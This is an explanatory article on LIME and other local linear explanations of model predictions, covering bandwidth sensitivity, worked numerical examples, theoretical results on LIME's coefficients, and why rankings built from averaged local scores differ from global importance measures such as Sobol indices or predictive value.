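# Local linear explanations of neural network predictions, and why they give no global importance ranking

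## What is a local linear explanation, and what would a global ranking of inputs measure?

A local linear explanation uses a weighted sum of an input's features to describe how a machine-learning model behaves near that input. Analysts compute these explanations after training, for models too complicated to read directly. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their first example is a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists a few entries from the patient's history with their weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

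The list concerns one patient, but hospitals, regulators and scientists often want to know which features matter most to the model across all patients. An obvious approach is to compute the local weights for every patient in a dataset, average their absolute values for each feature, and sort the features by the result. Whether this ranking means anything depends on what a local weight measures and what "matters most" means.

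### The slope at an input

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features and returns one number, such as a predicted price or, for a classifier, the probability of one class. A feature is one input variable, such as a column of a table, a word in a text or a patch of an image.

The model f(x) = x³ has a single feature, x. At x = 1 the output is 1 and the slope (the derivative) is 3, so a small increase in x raises the output by about three times as much. The straight line through that point with that slope is the tangent, 3x − 2. The tangent is close to the model at x = 1.1, where it gives 1.3 and the model gives 1.331, but far from it at x = 2, where it gives 4 and the model gives 8. The tangent is the best linear description near x = 1 because it is the only line whose error shrinks faster than the distance to 1 as x approaches 1.

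With several features there is one slope for each. It is the partial derivative: the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves a little and all the others stay put. The tangent line becomes a tangent plane. If the slopes at an input x are s1, s2 and so on, the plane's height at a nearby input z is

f(x) + s1·(z1 − x1) + s2·(z2 − x2) + …

and the slopes are the weights that a local linear explanation reports.

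The slope of the cubic is 3 at x = 1, 12 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. An explanation built from the tangent at x = 0 would therefore give zero weight to the model's only feature. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that if a model ignores a feature everywhere, the slope for that feature is zero at every input, but that a zero slope at one input is compatible with strong dependence elsewhere.

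### Two ways to go local

One way to get the weights is to take the exact derivative. The other is to choose a neighbourhood around the input, run the model on points in it, and fit a linear function to the outputs. This function is called a surrogate, which is a simple model that approximates the original in that neighbourhood. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original model's there. LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, counting the closer copies more heavily.

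*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) analysed eight popular methods, including LIME and plain gradients, and found that each one approximates the model around an input with a linear function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and the error they minimise. Plain gradients match the model's slopes in a neighbourhood that shrinks to a point, while LIME minimises the squared difference between the linear function's outputs and the model's over a neighbourhood of fixed size.

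The size of the neighborhood strongly affects the slope. The cubic's derivative at x = 0 is 0, but if we fit a line by least squares to all points within a distance r of zero, weighting them equally, its slope is 3r²/5. That is 0.15 for r = 0.5, 0.6 for r = 1, and 2.4 for r = 2. All three slopes, and the zero, are correct answers about the same model at the same input, but they describe different stretches of the model.

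Han and colleagues proved this as a theorem. If an explanation is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear function for the whole input space. That error is large for a strongly curved model, so asking for the best explanation at an input makes little sense without specifying the region it should cover.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple function meant to approximate the model on that region. The paper points out that such an explanation is useless at either extreme of region size. If the region contains only the input, a constant function matches the model perfectly but adds nothing to the prediction itself. If the region is the whole input space, the simple function has to approximate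 the entire model, and if it can, the complicated model is unnecessary.

One reason to fit a line, even though the derivative involves no choice of region, is that some models have no useful derivative. *ExplainReduce* (2025) gives the example of random forests, which average many decision trees, so their output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. A line can be fitted using only the model's outputs, and it can reflect those jumps. Even when a model has derivatives, the gradient at a point can be a poor basis for a linear approximation. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) followed the predictions of an image classifier, Inception V3, along a straight path from a picture to an altered version of it, and the predictions varied enough along the way that this could be a problem at either end.

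Neither route guarantees that the explanation holds for inputs outside the region. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they wrote that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity" and that features which are important globally may not be important locally, and vice versa. Their sketch of the method shows a dashed line that follows a classifier's curved boundary near one point but diverges from it further away. To give the user a view of the whole model, they proposed showing a small set of representative explanations.

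### Four meanings of "globally important"

A local weight has a fairly definite meaning once the region is fixed, but global importance does not. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) states that variable importance has no ground truth because it can be defined in several ways. Four of these definitions matter for rankings.

The weakest claim about a feature is that the model's output depends on it at all. Raskutti and colleagues say the output does not depend on a feature if some function of the other features alone gives the same output at every possible input. This is a yes-or-no property, so it cannot rank features. They also measure the size of the dependence as the largest change in output that altering the feature alone can produce, across all possible values of the other features. One can rank features by this number, but a feature's rank may then depend on a single unusual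 input.

A global ranking can instead use each feature's **share of variance**, which is how much of the variation in the model's output comes from that feature, over the data the model is used on. The standard measure is the total Sobol index, the fraction of the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean) that involves the feature, alone or jointly with others.

*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) gives the construction for independent features. It splits the model into a constant, a function for each single feature, a function for each pair, and so on, so that every piece averages to zero over any one of its own features. The pieces are then uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The total Sobol index of a feature is the sum of the variances of all the pieces that include it, divided by the variance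 of the output. Equivalently, it is the variance of the output when only that feature varies, averaged over the settings of the other features and divided by the total variance.

Their example has two features, independent and with the same spread, and the model f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2. Each feature supplies half the variance, so each has an index of 1/2. For 2·x1 + x2, the variances are in a ratio of 4 to 1, so the indices are 4/5 and 1/5. If x1 instead has only a tenth of the spread of x2, its index falls to just under 4%, even though the model is the same and x1 still has twice the slope. That is below the 5% that Roustant and colleagues mention as a possible threshold for dismissing a feature as not influential. The indices sum to 1 in a purely additive model like this one, but they can sum to more when features interact. For the product x1·x2, with both features averaging zero, each index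 is 1 because neither feature has any effect without the other.

**Predictive value.** A feature can also be considered important if the model performs worse without it, which is the definition used in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Measuring this requires the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs.

This meaning can easily give a different result from the other two. Raskutti and colleagues describe two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal, an outcome equal to both, and a model that outputs their average. The model depends on both features, since moving x1 from 0 to 2 while x2 stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet one could drop either feature and predict just as well from the other. A model can also depend on a feature that makes its predictions worse. Suppose the outcome is x1, and a badly trained model outputs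 x1 + x2, where x2 is independent noise with the same variance as x1. Half the output's variance comes from x2, and the predictions would improve without it.

People who agree that importance means predictive value can still get different rankings. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on a dataset of daily bike rentals with 731 observations and 12 features. The model fits well, with an R² of 0.90 on test data. They measured each feature's importance first by shuffling its values and then by retraining the model without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of data collection ranked in the top six both times, but in different orders.

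**Typical size of the local scores.** Finally, one can call a feature important if its attributions, the scores a local method gives it for individual predictions, are usually large across all inputs. An aggregation rule, most often the mean of the absolute values, combines each feature's attributions into one score. The attribution may be a LIME weight or a slope, but in current practice it is most often a SHAP value, which is the feature's contribution to one prediction, averaged over all sets of other features it could join.

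A ranking is reliable only relative to one of these meanings. The disagreements can occur even with simple models and uncorrelated data. One example is f(x1, x2) = 10·x1 + x2, where x1 is a rare alarm, equal to 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of x1. The slopes are 10 and 1 at every input, so an average of slopes ranks the alarm first. The total Sobol index also ranks it first, at about 80% against 20% for x2.

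Ranking inputs by mean absolute SHAP value puts the alarm last. For a sum of separate terms in independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its own term minus that term's average. The alarm's value is therefore 9.9 on the one input in a hundred where it goes off and −0.1 on the rest, for a mean absolute value of about 0.2. For x2 the value is always 0.5 or −0.5, so the mean absolute value is 0.5. Variance squares the deviations, so it gives a rare, large effect much more weight than a mean of absolute values does. People could reasonably prefer different rankings depending on whether they care more about extreme cases or ordinary ones.

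### What practitioners compute, and how they read it

Applied work usually ranks inputs by mean absolute SHAP value, which *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes as the common format for global SHAP reports. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), practitioners sort features by this number, interpret the top ones and discard the bottom ones, although the procedure lacks theoretical guarantees. A typical example is *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver. It averages absolute SHAP values over held-out samples for each of three models and combines the three lists into a consensus ranking.

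This computes the typical size of the local scores, but papers tend to describe it as if it had one of the other meanings. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends both SHAP values and permutation importance as ways to find the features that play a decisive role in the predictions. Permutation importance is the shuffling measure from the bike-rental example and concerns prediction error, so the guide gives two different quantities the same description. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of 190 studies, credits the same two methods with highlighting "key risk drivers". That is a stronger claim, because what drives a patient's risk is a fact about patients and surgery, which a score for a model's inputs does not establish.

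Ewald and colleagues point out that Sobol indices and pooled SHAP values are computed from the model's outputs without the true outcomes, so they cannot show whether the model would predict any worse without a feature. Averaging over inputs does not itself cause this limitation. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) observes that most global scores, including permutation importance, are averages of scores on individual data points. Permutation importance averages a change in prediction error on labelled data, while the usual SHAP ranking averages the size of a feature's contribution to the output.

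The difference shows in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict whether fragments of mutated tumour proteins will provoke an immune response. The study uses mean absolute SHAP as its global measure of importance, but warns that a feature with many categories can score high on this measure while carrying no information. One feature is the name of the gene, and the data contain 173 genes across only 199 fragments, which is far too few fragments per gene for a model to learn anything dependable. A high score for that feature would accurately describe the fitted model, whose outputs do shift with the gene's name, but it wouldn't show a biologist which genes matter.

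## How does LIME build a linear model around one input?

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of one input. The explanation consists of the surrogate's coefficients, which depend on the model and on several settings that the analyst chooses or, more often, leaves at the software's defaults.

### From an input to a fitted line

LIME first represents the input as a list of 1s and 0s, one for each feature that a person can understand. This lets it explain a text classifier's prediction in terms of words, even though the classifier may work with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. For a text, each value is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it. For an image, it is 1 if a patch keeps its pixels and 0 if a flat colour covers them. For a row of a table, it is 1 if a column's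 value falls in the same range as in the original row and 0 otherwise. The original input is therefore represented by all 1s.

This representation limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The presence or absence of particular patches can't explain that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

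Next, LIME sets some switches to 0 at random and builds the altered input for each new setting. The developers' 2016 blog post *LIME* uses the sentence "I hate this movie", with altered copies such as "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". LIME runs the model on every copy and records the output. For a classifier, LIME explains each class separately.

Each copy then receives a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

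π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, D is a measure of distance between them, and σ is the bandwidth, also called the kernel width. A copy identical to the original has weight 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and to 0.02 at 2σ. So only very similar copies count when σ is small, and all copies count about equally when it is very large.

The last step is to find the linear function that best fits the weighted results. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole problem as

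ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The model is f, and G is the set of candidate surrogates, here all linear functions of the switches. One such function is g, and z′ is the list of switch settings that produced the copy z. L is the weighted sum, over all copies, of the squared difference between the model's output and the surrogate's output. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω(g).

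LIME limits the explanation to K features because few people can make sense of a list of several hundred weights. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so the original method uses a shortcut based on the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. A strong enough penalty forces every coefficient to zero. As the penalty weakens, features enter the fit one after another, and LIME stops when it has K. It then refits those K features without the penalty, using weighted least squares.

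The current software does this a little differently. According to its documentation, the LIME package adds features one at a time by default when K is at most 6. For larger K, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the shrinkage hardly matters with the default of 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words. The package also returns the fit's R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. This measures fidelity on the sampled copies, and a low value suggests that no linear function describes the model well in that neighbourhood.

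The running time depends on the model and the number of copies, but not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes.

A coefficient estimates how much the output changes when a switch goes from 0 to 1. In an example from the developers' blog post, a random forest gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of belonging to the class "atheism". The explanation gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12, although both words come from the message's header and have nothing to do with religion. Without them, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's output was close to that when the developers deleted both words. These coefficients are not strictly slopes,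 because a word is either present or absent.

### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier returns the probability that a text is positive, and the text is "not good". There are only four versions of this text, so there is no need to sample. The classifier gives 0.2 for "not good", 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.5 for the empty text. The surrogate has the form

g = a + b·(not) + c·(good)

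where each word stands for its switch. It has three numbers to choose and four outputs to match, so it cannot usually match them all.

If all four versions have equal weight, each word's coefficient is the average output for the versions with that word minus the average for the versions without it. The versions with "not" average (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the versions without it average (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so the coefficient of "not" is −0.40. The versions with "good" average 0.55 and the versions without it average 0.45, so the coefficient of "good" is +0.10. The constant a is 0.65.

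Now let the weights be 1 for the original text, 0.5 for each one-word version and 0.1 for the empty text. The best fit becomes

g = 0.90 − 0.58·(not) − 0.08·(good)

and "good" now counts against a positive prediction.

| Version | Model's output | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
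| empty text | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

We can check the second fit by subtracting the surrogate's outputs from the model's, which gives errors of −0.04, +0.08, +0.08 and −0.40. Multiplied by the weights, they become −0.04, +0.04, +0.04 and −0.04. Least squares requires these weighted errors to sum to zero over all the versions, over the versions that contain "not", and over the versions that contain "good", and they do. The surrogate is now close to the model on the original text and far off on the empty text, where errors have little weight.

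The sign changes because the effect of "good" depends on the other word. Next to "not", adding "good" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2. On its own, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Equal weights average these two effects, −0.2 and +0.4, to get +0.10. The unequal weights put 80% on the first effect and 20% on the second, which gives −0.08. Someone who read the first explanation as a forecast would expect the probability to fall by 0.10 when "good" is removed from "not good", but it rises by 0.20.

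The equal-weight average over all combinations of the other words is called the Banzhaf value in game theory. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach −0.7 for "not" and −0.2 for "good", the "leave-one-out" effects of deleting each word from the original text while keeping the other. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect as two ways to summarise the same set of model outputs.

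If D is the ordinary Euclidean distance between lists of switches, deleting one word gives D² = 1 and deleting both gives D² = 2. The four weights are then 1, q, q and q², where q = exp(−1/σ²), and the coefficient of "good" is (0.4q − 0.2)/(1 + q). This coefficient is negative when q is below 0.5 and positive when q is above 0.5, so its sign flips at a bandwidth σ of about 1.2. Neither the classifier nor the text gives a reason to choose a σ on one side of that value rather than the other.

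The sign of a coefficient can also depend on the bandwidth in real documents. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. It was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Tuning does not solve the problem because, as Amoukou and Brunel point out, nobody knows the true local importance on real data, so there is no target to tune towards.

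A small bandwidth keeps the explanation local, but *GLIME* (2023) shows that it also leaves most samples with tiny weights. The fit then depends on the few samples close to the input, so repeated runs on the same input can give different explanations. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem for tabular data, and offers no better advice than to try several bandwidths and see whether the explanations make sense.

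### Text, images and tables

The three versions of LIME share the fitting step but differ in what a switch does and how they draw samples.

For a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number from 1 to d uniformly at random. It then chooses that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. For classifiers that use word order, the LIME package has a setting that treats each word position as a separate feature and replaces deleted words with a placeholder.

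Molnar's chapter applies LIME to a spam filter's prediction for the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In five altered copies of the comment, the predicted probability of spam is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is missing, so "channel!" receives all the weight. The explanation for a second comment, "PSY is a good guy", is accurate but not very informative. It gives every listed word a weight of zero because the filter classes the comment as legitimate whichever word is missing.

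Deleting words also produces text that the classifier never saw in training. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The classifier's output on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary sentences, but the surrogate still has to fit it. LIME-LLM instead uses a language model to fill the gaps, so that every copy is a fluent sentence. Half of the copies are meant to keep the predicted label and the other half to change it. To change the label, the method mainly replaces words that already seem influential, such as strong sentiment words.

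They tested this on 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, comparing the highest-scoring words with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. The ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, was 34% to 135% higher than for standard LIME, depending on the dataset. This shows better agreement with people but doesn't establish fidelity to the model, since a classifier can reach the right label through a word that no annotator would mark.

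Deleting fragments of words destroys the syntax of a text, and longer outputs make this problem worse. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore uses whole sentences as the features when it adapts LIME to text generated by language models.

For images, the features are superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours), because switching off single pixels would barely change the prediction. As *What does LIME really see in images?* describes, the software independently replaces each patch with its own average colour with probability one half. The 2016 paper used grey instead. If a patch is already nearly uniform, filling it with its average colour changes almost nothing, so its coefficient can be close to zero even when the model relies on it.

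The software usually displays the five patches with the largest positive coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar display for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, for which Inception's top prediction was "electric guitar", with probability 0.32. The highlighted patches included the fretboard, which looks much the same on acoustic and electric guitars.

Tables need an extra step, because a number such as age or income cannot be present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the software's default method, which divides each numerical column into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make each altered row, the software picks a random bin in every numerical column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. The switch is 1 if that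 bin contains the original value. Columns of categories work similarly, with the switch at 1 if the category matches the original.

The explanation therefore gives weights to ranges of values. For example, a weight for "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" compares that range with the rest of the column, and doesn't describe what happens if the value rises a little. Two rows whose values all fall in the same bins have the same altered copies and the same weights, apart from random variation, even if the values themselves differ. A value just across a bin's edge counts as different, however close it is to the original.

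The software draws each column independently, so it ignores any correlation between columns. For a table with height and weight columns, it would generate some very tall people with very low weights, and the surrogate would have to fit the model's outputs for them too.

The defaults also differ in how local they are. For text and images, D is the cosine distance, which equals 1 − √(1 − t) when a share t of the switches is at 0. For tabular data, D is the Euclidean distance between the lists of switches. The software computes the weight as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), so its bandwidth ν equals σ/√2 in the 2016 paper's formula. The last two rows of the table below follow from these formulas.

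| Default setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Bandwidth ν | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Weight with half the switches at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight with all the switches at 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

In the table version, a copy that differs from the original in every column gets 41% of the weight of an exact match, whatever the number of columns. With four bins per column, a typical copy differs from the original in three quarters of the columns. The result is closer to a summary of the whole table than the word "local" suggests.

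LIME has a related problem with images, because it practically never samples copies that closely resemble the original. If an image has 72 patches and each is replaced with probability one half, about seven in eight copies have between 30 and 42 patches replaced, with weights from 0.64 down to 0.37. *GLIME* notes more generally that weighting cannot produce a local explanation if none of the samples are near the input.

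Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogue several dozen variants meant to fix problems with LIME. These change how LIME forms features, draws samples, fits the surrogate or displays the result. One of them, OptiLIME, chooses the bandwidth automatically by balancing fidelity against stability. That makes the choice systematic, but it still depends on how much an analyst values each. A full description of a LIME explanation therefore includes the version and settings used.

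### The tests of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. For most models nobody knows which features those are, so they chose decision trees and sparse logistic regression, which people can read directly. They trained these models to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each dataset. They limited each model to at most 10 features for any one review.

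Each explanation could list up to 10 features. The score was recall, the fraction of the model's features that appeared in the explanation, averaged over the test reviews. LIME scored above 90% for both models on both datasets. A simpler method, which deleted the most influential words one by one, did much worse on decision trees because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

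This is good evidence that the sampling and fitting can pick out a few relevant words from a large vocabulary. But recall does not penalise wrong entries, so if a model used four words, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The test also ignored the signs, sizes and order of the coefficients, so giving "good" the wrong sign would not lower the score. And the models used the same word features as the explanations, with very few active at a time, which makes them easier to explain than a neural network that combines hundreds of words.

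Another experiment tested the coefficients more directly. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then tried to identify such predictions from the explanation alone, by subtracting the marked features' coefficients and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME did better than the three alternatives for all four types of classifier on both datasets. Doing well required the marked features' coefficients to add up to roughly the right total, at least near the point where the predicted class changes.

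The best-known experiment used human subjects and a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw 10 photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right and mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the same questions.

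| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority who had mentioned snow. The large rise from 12 to 25 suggests that the explanations directed people to the actual flaw. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of a second look and a repeated question. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison. The fall in trust was appropriate for this classifier, but the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

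The students were right to draw a conclusion about the whole classifier from 10 local explanations, because Ribeiro and colleagues had built it around a single cue that decided nearly every prediction. Almost any sample of explanations would therefore point to the same feature. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test a model that relies on different features for different inputs, or ask anyone to rank features. They did propose a score for a feature's importance across many explanations, which they used to choose examples to show to users. A later section discusses this score and other ways of pooling local scores.

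## What do LIME's coefficients reveal about the region around an input?

The 2016 tests checked whether LIME finds the features that a simple model uses, but not what the size and sign of a coefficient mean. A linear model is a good test case for this because its slopes are the same everywhere, so the right answer is known in advance and any discrepancy must come from LIME.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, for tabular data, each LIME coefficient equals the model's slope for that feature times a factor that depends on the bandwidth and on where the input lies in its bin. Two features with equal slopes can therefore get very different coefficients.

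### The theorem for tables

The theorem concerns a slightly simplified LIME. It keeps the software's four bins per column, but assumes that every column is normally distributed with the same spread. The fit has no ridge penalty or feature selection. A copy's weight depends on its distance from the input rather than on how many switches are 0, but otherwise follows the software's formula, with bandwidth ν.

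Consider one feature with slope a. Its values have mean m and standard deviation s, and the input's value x lies in a bin that runs from l to u. As the number of altered copies grows, the feature's coefficient approaches

β = −a·θ / (α·(1 − α))

To get α and θ, multiply the bell curve of the sampled values by the bell-shaped weights. The result is another bell curve, with centre c and standard deviation t:

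c = (ν²·m + s²·x) / (ν² + s²)

t² = ν²·s² / (ν² + s²)

The centre is close to the input's value if the bandwidth is small and close to the column's mean if it is large. α is the fraction of this curve's area that lies between l and u, or in other words the share of the total weight that goes to copies in the input's bin. θ compares the curve at the two edges of the bin:

θ = (t/√(2π)) · [exp(−(u − c)²/(2t²)) − exp(−(l − c)²/(2t²))]

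The formula is easier to read than it looks. −θ/α is the distance from c up to the feature's average value inside the bin. Dividing by 1 − α as well turns this into the gap between the average inside the bin and the average outside it. So

coefficient = slope × (weighted average inside the input's bin − weighted average outside it)

The surrogate's input records only whether the feature's value is inside the bin, so its coefficient can only reflect how the model's outputs inside the bin differ from those outside. For a linear model, this difference is the slope times the difference in the feature's values.

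Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula on f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, using a table with eight other columns that the model ignores. They ran LIME 20 times, with 10,000 altered copies per run. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, as the formula predicts, although the model's slopes for x1 and x2 are equal in size. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared but that of x1 did not. Someone who saw only that explanation would think the model ignores x2.

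A coefficient vanishes when the averages inside and outside the bin coincide, which happens when c is exactly halfway between l and u. Solving for the bandwidth gives

ν² = s² · (2x − l − u) / (l + u − 2m)

The right-hand side is positive only if the input's value is further from the column's mean than the middle of its bin. About half of each inner bin meets this condition. The two outermost bins extend to infinity and have no middle, so coefficients there cannot become zero in this way.

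### One slope, many coefficients

The formula also shows how a single feature's coefficient changes from input to input. Suppose the feature's slope is 10, its values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its bins meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

| Feature's value at the input | Coefficient at ν = 0.5 | Coefficient at ν = 1 | Coefficient at very large ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −8.5 | −11.3 | −16.9 |
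| 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 16.9 |

The negative coefficients at −1.5 are reasonable because this value falls in the lowest bin, and low values lower the output. The coefficients measure the effect of being in that bin rather than the effect of raising the feature, so a reader who takes their sign for the sign of the slope will misinterpret them.

The coefficient of −2.5 at 0.6 is harder to justify. With a small bandwidth, most of the weight outside the bin lies just above its upper edge. The feature averages 0.36 inside the bin and 0.61 outside it, so LIME's negative coefficient implies that a value between 0 and 0.67 lowers the output, but this is true only relative to slightly higher values.

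Coefficients from different inputs are therefore not on the same scale, even if the model is linear everywhere. Within one explanation, the coefficients can also rank features differently from their slopes. At a bandwidth of 1, a feature with slope 5 and value 1.5 gets a coefficient of 5.7, while a feature with slope 10 and value 0.1 gets 4.0. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

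In their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the software's default weights and again found coefficients proportional to the slopes of a linear model. Because those weights depend only on the switches, they leave the averages inside and outside a bin unchanged, and the factor does not depend on the bandwidth when the model is linear. The coefficients are then roughly those in the last column of the table. They no longer depend on an input's position within its bin, but they still depend on which bin it is in, and the same slope gets a coefficient about four times as large in an outer bin as in an inner one.

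For other models, the follow-up shows that a coefficient can still cancel to zero at some bandwidths under the default settings, as the coefficient of "good" did in the two-word example.

It also reports that LIME produces misleading artefacts on decision trees, whose output changes in steps. A coefficient can mislead even when the model has only one step. Suppose the output is 1 if the feature exceeds 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the bins are the same as before. About half the values in the bin from 0 to 0.67 exceed 0.3, compared with a third of the values drawn from the other three bins, so the coefficient is about 0.2. An input at 0.1, where the model outputs 0, gets the same coefficient as an input at 0.6, where it outputs 1.

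### Features that the model ignores

If the model never uses a feature, LIME correctly gives it a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, because the model's average output is the same inside and outside that feature's bin. This happened with the eight unused columns in the test. In the follow-up, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the result also holds for the default LIME software, without assuming that the model is linear.

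The result depends on LIME drawing each column independently. This creates unrealistic rows, but it also prevents a column that the model ignores from picking up importance from a correlated column that the model uses.

A model can use a feature whose coefficient is zero, as with x2 at a bandwidth of 0.53. A zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, but a coefficient that stays clearly away from zero over repeated runs is good evidence that the model uses it.

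It is less certain how well the formula for linear models applies to nonlinear ones. Garreau and von Luxburg tested it on a smooth nonlinear model of house prices, replacing the constant slopes of a linear model with the nonlinear model's slopes at the input. They found that LIME's coefficients roughly matched the formula at a bandwidth of 1. They expect the problems they found with linear models to be worse with complicated ones.

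### Coefficients for words

LIME does not use bins for text, and the results are better. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that represent a text by TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection, and the values are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Each word contributes its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value to the output.

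They found that LIME's coefficient is about 1.36 times this contribution, and that words with no weight in the model get about zero. The factor is above 1 because the scaling raises the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes some, so each surviving word counts for more in the altered copies than in the original. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and a text in which no single word dominates, but it closely matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words.

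The factor is nearly the same for every word and every such text. For a linear text model, LIME therefore ranks the words correctly, and even coefficients from different texts are roughly comparable, but neither is guaranteed for tabular data.

Rules that combine words are another matter. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains all of p particular words and 0 otherwise. Deleting any one of them from a text that has them all lowers the output by 1. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, at a large bandwidth and in a long text, each of the p words gets a coefficient of about

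6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

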